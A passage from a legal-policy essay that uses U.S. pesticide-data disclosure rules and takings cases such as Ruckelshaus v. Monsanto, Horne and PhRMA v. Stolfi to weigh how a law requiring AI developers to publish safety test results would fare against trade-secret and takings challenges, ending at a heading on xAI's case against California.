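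Anyone who requests a study must sign a form. EPA's current version has requesters affirm that they don't work for a business that makes, sells or distributes pesticides outside the United States, that they don't want the study in order to give or sell it to one, and that they won't deliver it to one deliberately or through negligence. Lying on the form can be a crime. EPA must also record who receives the data and whom they represent, and share this information with the company that submitted the data.

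EPA's October 1984 *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* says it would be illegal to sign the affirmation while planning to publish an entire unpublished toxicity study, because a foreign regulator might accept the published copy. Requesters may sign if they plan to publish only brief excerpts, summaries and critiques, which probably wouldn't satisfy a foreign regulator.

It is less clear what happens if someone signs honestly and later publishes the whole study. EPA took no position on whether the law restricts people after they receive the data. It warned that some companies believed the law did and might sue, and suggested storing the data securely and getting legal advice before publishing. A 1982 House bill would have let companies sue people who willfully leaked studies for a commercial purpose and collect three times their losses, but it didn't become law.

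EPA's registration manual says that representatives of multinational companies may view full data but not copy them. They can apparently learn what a study found, but can't take the document that a foreign regulator would want. In practice, section 10(g) prevents reuse more than it keeps the findings secret.

### The cost to journalists and researchers

In December 2007, the Washington Post reported on unpublished tests of streams and rivers for the weedkiller atrazine, using documents it got from a nonprofit news service. The manufacturer, Syngenta, had surveyed 40 watersheds. In two of them, both in Missouri, atrazine reached EPA's "level of concern" in both 2004 and 2005, according to Eilperin's *High levels of weedkiller found in streams*.

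SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that Eilperin disclosed some of the data but said restrictions prevented her from sharing all of it. An EPA official told her that people had to sign the form to see the data because Syngenta considered some of it proprietary. SEJournal concluded that section 10(g) seemed to rule out publication in any form, since multinational companies could read whatever was published.

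EPA's explanation of the restriction allows summaries and excerpts, and the Post reported the main findings. Some of the data may also have been available elsewhere, because EPA had agreed in a 2006 legal settlement to give the public access to atrazine monitoring data early the next year. But journalists still couldn't safely post a complete set of restricted data for readers to check. Syngenta had taken about 10,000 samples, and readers can't tell from a few quoted figures whether a reporter chose them fairly.

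Scientists who reanalyze a study from EPA have a similar problem. They can publish their calculations but may not be able to post the study, although Lutter and colleagues note that *Nature* and other leading journals require authors to make their data available. Anyone who wants to check the work might have to request another copy of the study.

Some experts may be unable to sign a statement that they aren't agents of a multinational pesticide company. In the paper by Lutter and colleagues, two of the six authors disclosed that they had consulted for pesticide manufacturers. If a consultant counts as an agent, EPA can't knowingly give that person a study without its owner's consent. Other people, such as a farmworker investigating an illness or a scientist who hopes for industry funding, may not want the manufacturer to learn their names.

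According to PEER's *Secret Science in EPA Pesticide Regulation* (2018), a requester who finds a hazard in a pesticide already on sale has to petition EPA to cancel its registration, a slow process during which the pesticide stays on the market.

### Would the promise work online?

EPA could put studies online and require people to log in and sign the form first. It has sorted documents this way before, in its *Pesticides Public Regulatory Docket*, which had one category for anyone, another for people who could sign the form, and a third for material that companies claimed was confidential.

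A login would be much faster than a separate request for each study, but it wouldn't be very secure. One careless or dishonest user could post a study publicly, and EPA couldn't get it back. The threat of prosecution in the United States might also do little to deter a company with no staff or business there.

The EU now publishes studies online but restricts how they can be used. Its 2019 transparency law leaves intellectual property and data exclusivity rights in place, according to Cefic, the European chemical industry's association. EFSA's *Intellectual Property Rights Notice* lets people download and print documents but says the agency isn't responsible for what they do with them. A competitor can therefore read a study without gaining the right to use it for its own EU approval.

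These rights may not help a company in countries that don't recognize them. Before the EU adopted the law, Managing IP's *Germany* warned that competitors outside Europe could see sensitive data during the application process, which could take up to 59 months. This concern is reasonable, especially if a foreign regulator would accept a study that a competitor had downloaded.

European publication also weakens section 10(g). If a company submits the same study in the US and the EU, a multinational competitor may be able to download it from EFSA. EPA says its restriction on publishing doesn't apply to data that is already freely available. For studies EFSA has published, EPA's form inconveniences American researchers without doing much to protect the company. The form still matters for older studies, because the EU's rules apply only to new applications, according to EFSA's *Transparency in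 risk assessment*.

### Did disclosure reduce pesticide research?

Pesticide companies predicted that disclosure would discourage research. The Supreme Court noted in 1984 that Monsanto had "continued to expand its research and development" after Congress required disclosure in 1978. The Court added that the company could have kept its data secret by selling a pesticide only abroad. Monsanto evidently considered the American market worth the disclosure.

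But this is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless. Court orders and agreements with the EPA kept many companies' studies secret for years after 1978, so Monsanto was mostly reacting to the threat of disclosure. It was also suing to have the rules struck down.

The trial court had found that a pesticide takes 14 to 22 years to develop and typically costs $5 million to $15 million a year for several of those years. Much of Monsanto's research in the early 1980s must therefore have begun before 1978. A company that has already spent ten years on a chemical may finish developing it even if the new rules would have stopped it from starting.

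The exclusive use period in the same law also made research more profitable, so Monsanto might have expanded its research for that reason, despite disclosure. Patents, crop prices and the rising cost of required tests also affected what companies spent, so a change in total research spending wouldn't show the effect of disclosure.

Counting new pesticides has the same problem, and the numbers are small. Companies introduced only ten in 1974. With an average of about ten a year, chance alone would often move the count up or down by three.

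A better test would compare companies' research on products covered by a disclosure rule with similar research on products that aren't. The EU's new rules might eventually allow this comparison, but if new pesticides still take well over a decade to develop, it is too early to look for an effect on how many reach the market.

The evidence therefore does not support the companies' prediction, but it also does not establish that disclosure did no harm. Monsanto kept investing under a law that required disclosure but also offered exclusive use of the data. Exclusive use of safety data makes little sense for AI, so AI developers would not get the same reward, and Monsanto's experience is even weaker evidence of how they would respond.

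### What safety data add to using the model

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish detailed system cards, but AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and how they train and fine-tune their models, according to Hall and colleagues. Section 10(d) makes a similar distinction between a product's effects and how a company makes it. Developers apparently don't think headline results tell competitors much, though they choose which results to publish and may be withholding the most useful ones.

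A competitor can also learn a lot by using the model. If OpenAI reports that its new model is good at biology, a competitor can buy access and run its own biology test the same day. It can compare the model with its own, look for weaknesses, and see which requests the model refuses.

Published safety data could still tell the competitor some things that ordinary use would not:

- how the model performs without safeguards;
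- what an unreleased model can do;
- which safeguards the developer tried and abandoned;
- how the testers got the best performance out of the model.

Results from tests run without safeguards might show a competitor that some ability is achievable, but not how to achieve it. Information about failed safeguards could save the competitor months of work. That is a real loss for the developer, but the public benefits if other companies avoid the same mistake. Hall and colleagues similarly point out that publishing a computer security flaw lets other designers learn what not to do.

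Prompts and testing tools could be more valuable to competitors, which is another reason to let developers withhold the exact versions while they are still using them.

Competitors are also close behind. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. When a lead is this short, secrets lose their value sooner, but each month of the lead matters more. A developer therefore has a better case for delaying the release of a new testing method than for keeping it secret permanently.

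Competitors may learn more valuable secrets from a company's former employees than from its safety data. An engineer who changes jobs may know how the company trained its best model, which a safety report doesn't have to explain. Attorneys cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees.

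### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

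The Chinese and American governments disagree about whether distillation is unfair. Chinese officials have defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several.

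A company that wants to distill a competitor's model needs many of that model's answers. It can get them by asking the model questions on the subjects it cares about. A table of safety scores would be almost useless for this, and a few dozen sample transcripts wouldn't help much.

A hundred thousand complete transcripts might help a competitor, especially if they included reasoning that the developer hides from customers or answers from a version without safeguards. A law that made transcripts public should therefore limit bulk release. The developer could publish a random sample, along with the important failures, and let approved researchers examine the rest.

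A promise like the one in section 10(g) would be a poor defense. Foreign competitors can already read American developers' reports online, and a company willing to break a developer's terms of use might also lie on a form. Since safety results don't carry over to another model, copying section 10(g) would mostly burden honest researchers.

### When would a developer test less?

Disclosure could still discourage testing if it saves competitors enough money. Consider a developer deciding whether to pay for a new safety test that no law requires. Let:

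- *C* be the cost of the test;
- *n* be the number of competitors that would use the published material;
- *f* be the fraction of the cost that each competitor saves;
- *k* be the profit the developer loses for each dollar a competitor saves.

If the developer can keep the test secret, it should run the test whenever the benefit to the company is greater than *C*. The benefit might come from avoiding an accident or reassuring customers. If it has to publish, it should run the test only when the benefit is greater than:

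*C* × (1 + *n* × *k* × *f*)

Suppose the test costs $5 million, four competitors would use it, and the developer loses 25 cents for every dollar each of them saves. These figures and the fractions in the table are invented.

| What the developer publishes | Fraction each competitor saves | Developer's lost profit | Benefit needed to justify the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and a general description | 5% | $250,000 | $5.25 million |
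| A detailed method with examples | 40% | $2 million | $7 million |
| The complete test | 80% | $4 million | $9 million |

If a test were worth $6 million to the developer, the developer would run it under the first rule but not the other two. At $10 million, the developer would run it under all three.

The fraction depends on the type of test. Computing costs for simple automated questions have fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At those prices, the cost of running 10,000 questions would fall from $3,000 to $4.

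Most of the cost of a test made up of questions is likely to be in writing and checking them, and a competitor that had the complete test could avoid that cost. A trial that measures how much a model helps people in a laboratory, however, needs new participants for each model. A competitor that had the published instructions would save some planning but would still have to pay for its own trial.

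Competitors' savings can also lead to more testing. Suppose the $5 million test is worth only $4 million to each of the four competitors, so none of them would develop it alone. If the developer publishes a detailed method, each competitor can run the test for $3 million, and all five companies use it. But if the developer decides not to create the test because of the publication rule, none of them can use it.

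Mandatory testing largely solves this problem. If the law requires the test, the developer can't avoid the $2 million loss by skipping it, and can only decide whether to release the model. Few companies would give up a successful model over the full $7 million, which is 1.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the threshold in the state laws.

Even if the law requires a test, the developer could still do only the minimum, because disclosure would discourage a more thorough version. Suppose the required test costs $3 million and a more thorough one costs $2 million more. If competitors also save 40% of that extra cost, and the developer counts their $800,000 saving as its own loss, the improvement has to be worth $2.8 million to the developer instead of $2 million.

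Lawmakers can reduce that effect by publishing the results of voluntary tests while letting developers keep the reusable parts secret for a limited time. In the example, publishing only results and a general description would lower the hurdle for the improvement from $2.8 million to $2.1 million.

The formula leaves out bad publicity. A developer may avoid a voluntary test because it expects an embarrassing result, even if competitors would learn nothing useful. Protecting trade secrets wouldn't change that decision, but requiring the test would.

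## When forced disclosure counts as a taking of property

A company that loses a trade secret to a disclosure law may seek payment under the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. A regulation can be a taking even if officials seize nothing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide studies is usually not a taking, because a company that applies for a registration knows the terms before it submits its data. But the government may owe compensation if it promised secrecy when it received the data and later disclosed them.

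Courts still disagree about whether this reasoning applies to products that are less dangerous than pesticides or don't need a license.

### Monsanto's lawsuit

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave EPA. The company guarded the data closely and used them to develop other products. After Congress opened such studies to the public in 1978, Monsanto sued to stop EPA from publishing the data or relying on them to approve competitors' products.

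A federal trial court in Missouri agreed with Monsanto in 1983. It found that the rules on reliance gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense," and that publication would effectively destroy Monsanto's property for little public benefit, since people could trust EPA's approval and the label. The court declared the provisions on reliance, payment and disclosure unconstitutional and permanently barred EPA from enforcing them.

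EPA appealed, and the Supreme Court asked four questions:

1. Did the Fifth Amendment protect Monsanto's data as property?
2. If so, would EPA take that property by publishing the data or relying on them?
3. Would the taking be for a public use?
4. Did the law provide just compensation?

The Court had never squarely decided whether a trade secret could be property protected by the Takings Clause. It held that the data were protected to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. It reasoned that a trade secret is much like other property, since an owner can sell it or put it in a trust, and a bankruptcy trustee can take it over. EPA argued that FIFRA overrode any state property rights in the data. The Court rejected this argument because the constitutional protection would be worthless if Congress could cancel property rights this way.

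Monsanto therefore won an important point for every company with a trade secret, though it lost most of the case.

### Why the date of submission mattered

Courts usually weigh three factors to decide whether a regulation is a taking: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations. This is known as the *Penn Central* test, after a 1978 case about a New York landmark. In *Monsanto*, the Court found the third factor strong enough to settle the question for much of the data. The company's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each study.

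| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | FIFRA did not mention disclosure of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not disclose designated trade secrets | Possibly |
| From October 1, 1978 | The public could see safety data, including trade secrets | No |

Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for the most recent data, because it knew when it submitted them that EPA could publish them. For data from the middle period, Congress had given what the Court called an "explicit governmental guarantee" of confidentiality. Monsanto submitted its secrets relying on that guarantee, and EPA would break it by publishing them.

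Because of the promise, publishing a study might have cost the government millions of dollars if Monsanto had submitted it in September 1978, but nothing if Monsanto had submitted the same study in October.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law and that it had marked them as secret when it submitted them. EPA's use or disclosure would also have to conflict with the promise. If EPA had relied on the data for a competitor's product, Monsanto would have a claim only if arbitration had failed to compensate it for its loss.

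The oldest data were the hardest case because a general criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, already punished federal employees who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. The majority held that the Act did not guarantee companies confidentiality, since Congress could later authorize disclosure. Pesticides had long been a public concern, so Monsanto should have known that Congress might do so.

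Justice O'Connor disagreed. She thought publishing data from before 1972 would be a taking, because federal law banned it, the government's policy was to keep the studies confidential, and applicants expected secrecy. She pointed out that the industry was at least as heavily regulated after 1972, yet the majority thought companies could expect secrecy then. She also found it strange that a promise should count only if it appeared near the pesticide rules in the U.S. Code, since Monsanto's lawyers "undoubtedly do read the Code."

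O'Connor wanted the trial court to find more facts about EPA's internal use of the old data. That court had found only two instances before October 1972 in which the government used Monsanto's data to approve a competitor's product, and Monsanto hadn't known about either in advance.

O'Connor had the better account of what companies expected. The majority's rule is easier for legislators to follow, because they can avoid most liability by not promising secrecy. The rule matters for AI laws that now keep some filings confidential, such as California's, which exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests. If California later opened old reports that contained trade secrets, developers could compare themselves to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, when the pesticide statute promised to keep trade secrets confidential.

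### A taking can be legal if the government pays

The trial court found that EPA's reliance on Monsanto's data served a private purpose, because competitors benefited most. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a taking can be for public use even if private companies are the main beneficiaries. It accepted Congress's goals of avoiding duplicate research, increasing competition and getting products to buyers sooner as a sufficient public purpose.

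Publishing the data served the public more directly. The justices left Congress to decide how much disclosure was best, but noted that disclosure could help people judge risks specific to their own use of a pesticide. A beekeeper, for instance, might care about a result that hardly matters to someone spraying a kitchen.

The trial court was also wrong to block the law. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, but not in advance. Under the federal Tucker Act, Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation after a taking. Because it could sue, the company could not get an injunction, a court order stopping EPA from acting.

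Suppose EPA relies on a 1975 study to approve a competitor's product, and the study owner's secret loses $5 million in market value as a result. If arbitrators order the competitor to pay $3 million, the owner can seek the other $2 million from the government. If EPA publishes the study instead, FIFRA provides no payment, so the owner has to seek the whole loss from the government.

The compensation might differ greatly from the cost of the tests. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. In *Monsanto*, the Court said a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. A study that cost $2 million might therefore be worth very little if every competitor already has its own version, or far more than it cost if it would let a competitor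 enter the market years early.

The ruling on data from 1972 to 1978 left FIFRA intact. The Court found "no constitutional infirmity in the challenged provisions" and vacated the trial court's judgment. It postponed Monsanto's objections to arbitration because no arbitrator had yet made an award involving the company's data. The justices took up arbitration the next year in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*.

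A right to compensation protects a company's secret much less than an injunction does, because EPA can publish the study while the company is still arguing about how much it is worth.

### How voluntary is the bargain?

The Court's central argument was that voluntarily submitting data in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide "can hardly be called a taking," as long as the company knows the terms and they are rationally connected to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto objected that Congress was making it give up property to get a government benefit. The Court answered that Monsanto had not disputed the government's power to regulate pesticides, and that a company unwilling to accept the terms could choose to sell only abroad.

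Companies accept these terms voluntarily only in a limited sense, because refusing means giving up the American market after years of development. The trial court found that the average company tests 20,000 chemicals for every active ingredient it brings to market, and Monsanto about 10,000, so few companies would casually abandon a successful ingredient. A company with a product already on sale has even less choice when EPA orders new studies.

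A company can still keep its data secret by not selling the product, which it could not do if it were ordered to hand over the data regardless.

If consent is all that matters, the Court's argument would also let a government demand a farmer's tractor in exchange for permission to sell wheat and call the deal voluntary. The bargain in *Monsanto* is easier to defend because the government asked for information about the danger of the product it was allowing the company to sell.

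The Court also relied on *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), in which a syrup manufacturer challenged a Kansas labeling rule because it would reveal the makeup of its product. The justices held that a manufacturer's right to secrecy was subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product, and the state didn't have to pay the manufacturer.

*Corn Products* supports requiring disclosure even for an ordinary food, so a government may not need to offer a license in return. But the rule concerned what was in the syrup, not years of expensive test data. The Court also decided the case long before it created the *Penn Central* test or held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. The case is good authority for requiring sellers to tell buyers what they are buying, but it doesn't show that a state can publish anything a manufacturer knows.

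### Cigarette ingredients

Massachusetts tested that limit in 1996 when it required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health." The state wanted to study how additives interact and help smokers make better-informed choices.

The companies sued and won in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* (First Circuit, 2002). They had spent millions of dollars developing formulas for brands worth billions. Competitors had tried to copy the formulas by analyzing the cigarettes but failed. The companies argued that an ingredient list would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute that publication would probably destroy the formulas' secrecy.

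Massachusetts argued that, as in *Monsanto*, the companies got something valuable in return, the right to sell tobacco in the state. The lead opinion rejected this comparison, holding that letting a company sell a legal product was not equivalent to a pesticide registration, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by the drug manufacturers' association, PhRMA, which relies on the case. The opinion also found the law poorly tailored to its health goal and its benefits too speculative to justify destroying the secrets, according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002).

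The decision is less authoritative than it looks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) explains that only three judges heard the case and that they split three ways: Judge Torruella wrote the lead opinion, Judge Selya agreed with the result, and Judge Lipez dissented. In its petition, PhRMA treats the lead opinion as the view of the whole court.

The Massachusetts law also differed from section 10(d) of FIFRA in allowing ingredient lists to be published, which can help a competitor copy a cigarette. FIFRA normally keeps a pesticide's inert ingredients secret, and EPA can override that secrecy only by meeting a stricter test than whether publication "could reduce" a risk. *Reilly* is therefore a better argument against publishing recipes than against publishing safety results.

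Texas required the companies to submit ingredient lists for each brand but did not publish trade secrets. The companies complied and never challenged the law, so they seem to have found confidential submission acceptable.

The remedy in *Reilly* is harder to reconcile with *Monsanto*. The First Circuit upheld an injunction instead of leaving the companies to seek compensation after disclosure. The Tucker Act covers claims against the United States, not against Massachusetts. Holland & Knight noted that the decision left the availability of injunctions unsettled. A federal disclosure law that takes property might stay in force if the government compensates the owners, while a court might block a similar state law.

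### Raisins are not pesticides

The Supreme Court limited *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to stabilize raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused and turned away the trucks the government sent to collect the raisins. The government fined the family about $480,000 for the missing raisins and just over $200,000 more for disobeying.

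The government argued that growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and could sell their grapes for wine instead. Chief Justice Roberts replied that "Let them sell wine" was probably little comfort to the growers. He noted that the government might be able to ban raisin sales without that counting as a taking, but it still couldn't seize the raisins without paying for them. So even if the government can ban a product, it can't demand whatever it wants in exchange for allowing its sale.

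Roberts refused to treat ordinary commerce as a favor comparable to a license for dangerous chemicals. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, quotes the passage in *The right to use your property isn't a privilege the government can force you to pay for*. The opinion added, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," according to *Takings Clause*, a summary of the case.

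Eight justices joined this part of the opinion. It leaves *Monsanto* intact for pesticides and probably for other hazardous products, but makes it much harder to argue that every seller has agreed to whatever the government demands. *Horne* also involved the taking of actual raisins, so it is less clear how the case applies when officials publish information that the company can still use.

### Could disclosure be an automatic taking?

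In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers visit farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was automatically a taking. The Court did not weigh the *Penn Central* factors, because the state had appropriated the farms' right to keep people out.

*Cedar Point* could matter for trade secrets because *Monsanto* described the right to exclude others as central to owning one. If *Cedar Point* applied to information, any forced publication of a trade secret could be a taking, even if the company had known about the rule for years. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, warns that the language of *Cedar Point*, taken seriously, would invalidate a very wide range of regulation, though she notes that the majority denied it would have such broad effects.

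So far, *Cedar Point* hasn't displaced *Monsanto*. *Cedar Point* concerned people physically entering land, and it kept the more flexible test for regulations that restrict how owners use their property. The majority also said, in reasoning close to that of *Monsanto*, that the government could generally require access for reasonable safety inspections as a condition of a permit or registration. It gave pesticide inspections as an example.

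### Oregon's drug prices

The most important recent case is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases. The state normally keeps trade secrets out of the published reports but must include them if the public interest requires it. Companies had claimed thousands of trade secrets in their filings, and Oregon had never used this exception.

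PhRMA sued anyway. It argued that every possible use of the exception would be a taking without compensation, and a federal trial court agreed.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025. It called the exception "materially indistinguishable" from the disclosure rule that applied to Monsanto's data after 1978. Companies knew the terms and could sell elsewhere if they valued their secrets more than their Oregon sales. Drugs had also long been heavily regulated, and Oregon had recognized a public interest exception to trade secret protection for decades.

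The other *Penn Central* factors didn't support PhRMA's claim either. The judges noted that a trade secret may be a large collection of data, which could keep most of its value if the state published only part of it. They also saw disclosure as an ordinary regulation, not a physical seizure.

Comparing drugs with pesticides rather than raisins is reasonable, since both can be dangerous, but the comparison between price reports and safety studies is less convincing. *Horne* distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about information on a product's hazards, and a patient can't learn about a drug's side effects from what it costs to make. The Ninth Circuit itself said that companies may have especially weak expectations of secrecy for health and safety information.

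Leaving Oregon may also be less realistic than the court suggested. PhRMA points out that the law covers any manufacturer whose drug is sold in Oregon, even if a national wholesaler brought it there. To avoid the law, a manufacturer might have to stop supplying wholesalers across the country.

The Ninth Circuit, however, decided only that PhRMA hadn't shown that every disclosure would be a taking. A company could still sue if Oregon published a particular secret, and the court said the result would depend on the information and the public interest in it. PhRMA therefore overstates its loss when it says in its petition that, under the ruling, drug manufacturers can never bring takings claims over their trade secrets.

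PhRMA also says that the decision conflicts with *Reilly*. The lead opinion in *Reilly* did reject an argument that the Ninth Circuit accepted. But the Ninth Circuit cites two later First Circuit cases where judges held that companies in heavily regulated industries should expect less secrecy or protection, so the First Circuit's position is less firm than PhRMA suggests.

The conflict with the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for compensation from the United States, is subtler. According to PhRMA, that court treats heavy regulation as one of three considerations, along with whether the owner knew about the problem that led to the new rule and whether the owner could have anticipated such a rule. In a 2003 case, the court found a taking even though the owners had joined a heavily regulated program for low-income housing.

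The Supreme Court may settle some of this. On June 22, 2026, it asked the federal government whether the Court should take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, writes that the Court makes about a dozen such requests a term and hears roughly 70% to 75% of the cases. xAI, an AI developer that is challenging California's training-data law, has filed a brief supporting the drug manufacturers (*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, 2026).

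### Should disclosure be a condition of selling?

Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, thinks courts have been asking the wrong question. She argues that trade secret law once focused on fair competition and commercial morality, for example by stopping a company from stealing a competitor's methods. Lawyers and economists later recast trade secrets as intellectual property, and companies began using them against the public as well as competitors.

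She cites technology companies that claimed statistics on the diversity of their staff as trade secrets, Bank of America, which made the same claim about executive bonuses after a government bailout, and airbag manufacturers, which made it about how their airbags perform. Not all of these claims succeeded, but the public rarely has the facts or the money to challenge them.

Kapczynski finds a better rule in early Supreme Court cases. Even when judges regularly struck down labor and economic laws to protect property and contract rights, they rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. From these cases she concludes that governments can require disclosure as a condition of sale whenever the information helps show the nature of a product or service. Under this rule, a legislature wouldn't need to create a license first or show that the company had received a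 special benefit.

PhRMA replies that selling a lawful product isn't a favor from the government. It argues that if companies give up their trade secrets by selling in a regulated market, a state could demand almost any property on the same terms, including machinery and land. It also argues that companies will have less reason to develop products if any state can publish the trade secrets that make those products valuable.

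PhRMA is right that "highly regulated" is a poor boundary, because most large industries are regulated in some way. But PhRMA ignores the reason for disclosure when it draws a comparison with land and machinery. A buyer has a much stronger claim to know whether a product is dangerous than to own part of the factory that makes it.

Kapczynski's principle has its own problem, because almost anything can help show the nature of a product. A complete recipe can, and so can the design of the software behind a social media feed, which she thinks states should be able to make public. If courts accepted her principle in full, companies might have few secrets about the products they sell.

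Safety data are a much easier case for her principle than recipes. People who read a study showing that a pesticide causes tumors learn what the product might do to them, and *Horne* treated disclosure of such hazards as different from taking raisins. Neither *Monsanto* nor *Horne* addresses products that may be dangerous but that companies can sell without approval, such as frontier AI models.

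## Whether an AI disclosure law would survive in court

A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety test results would probably survive a constitutional challenge, as long as it covered only future models and required facts rather than opinions. Developers could challenge it as a taking of their trade secrets or as compelled speech, which the First Amendment limits. No court has decided such a case. The closest is xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, which the Ninth Circuit heard in November 2026.

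### What does the developer get in return?

Monsanto could not keep its newer studies secret, partly because it had received the right to sell pesticides in exchange for them. A frontier developer can already release a model in the United States without anyone's permission, so if a state orders it to publish its tests, it can argue that it has given up property and received nothing.

Federal policy in 2026 hasn't changed this, because the White House's testing program is voluntary. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require come a little closer to a fair exchange for trade secrets, but the developer gets a receipt rather than an approval, and a court might not accept that as enough.

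The lack of a license would defeat a disclosure law only if the license was the main reason Monsanto lost. The Supreme Court also relied on the company's advance knowledge of the rules and on the public's long-standing concern about pesticides. Danger is the most convincing of these grounds. If advance notice were enough, a state could take almost anything by announcing its plans early. But a company that sells something dangerous has a weak claim to keep evidence of the danger secret, whether or not it needed permission to sell.

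Oregon's drug-price law survived partly because governments had regulated drug companies heavily for decades. California's first frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026, so a developer could reasonably reply that it had no similar history of regulation to put it on notice. That argument will weaken the longer the new laws stay in force.

### Four ways to write the law

A legislature could simply order developers to publish their safety test results. This would cover every developer above a certain size, including those with the most to hide, but it is the design most exposed to a takings claim. A developer would cite the Massachusetts cigarette case, which the state lost. Massachusetts had wanted to publish recipes, though, so a state that required only safety results, not training methods, would be in a better position.

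Alternatively, a state could make disclosure a condition of registering a model. This design is the closest to FIFRA, but the regulator would need real power to refuse a dangerous model. The required disclosure would also have to fit the danger. The Supreme Court requires conditions on building permits to be related and roughly proportional to the harm a project may cause, and in 2024 it applied this test to conditions set by legislatures. It isn't clear that the test covers trade secrets. Even if it does, a registration law that required tests of dangerous capabilities would probably pass it, while one that required the developer's whole training recipe might not.

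The government could also require safety data as a condition of buying a model. A developer that disliked the terms could refuse the contract and keep selling to everyone else, so it would be hard to call the exchange a taking. The condition should cover only the models the government buys, because the Supreme Court has held that the government can't use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it funds. The weakness is that a developer that doesn't sell to the government wouldn't have to publish anything.

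Finally, the government could offer protection from lawsuits. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would publish documents describing the model and how it should behave, and could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. That redaction rule would be too broad in a mandatory law, but it is easier to defend in a voluntary exchange because a developer that values its secrets more than the protection can decline.

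If a developer sees a 1% chance each year of a $500 million judgment that the law would block, the protection is worth about $5 million a year, and the developer should agree to publish if doing so would cost it less than that. But if its unpublished test results look bad, it may refuse even though a competitor would learn nothing useful from them. People injured by the product would also lose a right to sue, and the RISE Act's focus on professional services makes that bill a poor fit for catastrophic risks.

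| Design | What the developer gets | Can it refuse and still sell? | Takings risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to publish** | Nothing specific | No | Highest | Depends on courts accepting danger as a sufficient reason |
| **Registration** | Permission to release | No | Low, if the regulator can really say no | Needs a licensing system |
| **Government purchase** | A sale | Yes, to other customers | Very low | Misses developers that don't sell to the government |
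| **Protection from liability** | Fewer lawsuits | Yes | Very low | Developers with the most to hide may decline |

### Models released before and after a law

The ruling in *Monsanto* depended on what the law provided when the company submitted each study. Under a simple duty to publish, an AI developer never submits anything to the government, so a court would have to choose another date, perhaps when the developer built a test, ran it or released the model.

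Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that makes all safety tests public from January 2028, with no exception for trade secrets. A developer that builds and runs a test in 2028 can hardly claim that it expected secrecy.

When the same developer released an earlier model in 2026, it published a report under SB 53 and redacted a testing method as a trade secret. SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted text for five years. If the new law required the developer to disclose that text, it could argue that its position is like Monsanto's in the years when federal law promised to protect trade secrets, and it would have a good chance of winning.

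A test built in 2026 and used again on a 2028 model is harder to classify because it produces new results with an old method. The developer could avoid disclosing the method by switching to another test, though a replacement might cost millions of dollars. A sensible law would require developers to disclose the new results immediately but protect older methods for a few more years.

SB 53 gives developers a weaker assurance of secrecy than Monsanto had under the 1972 pesticide law, which barred EPA from publishing trade secrets it had received. SB 53 only lets a developer redact passages from a document, and it does not rule out a stricter law later. But New York and Illinois have copied the clause, and the longer all three states let developers withhold trade secrets, the more reasonably developers can expect to keep doing so. A legislature that expects to tighten the rule should give notice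 now that the right to redact may end for future models.

### xAI's case against California

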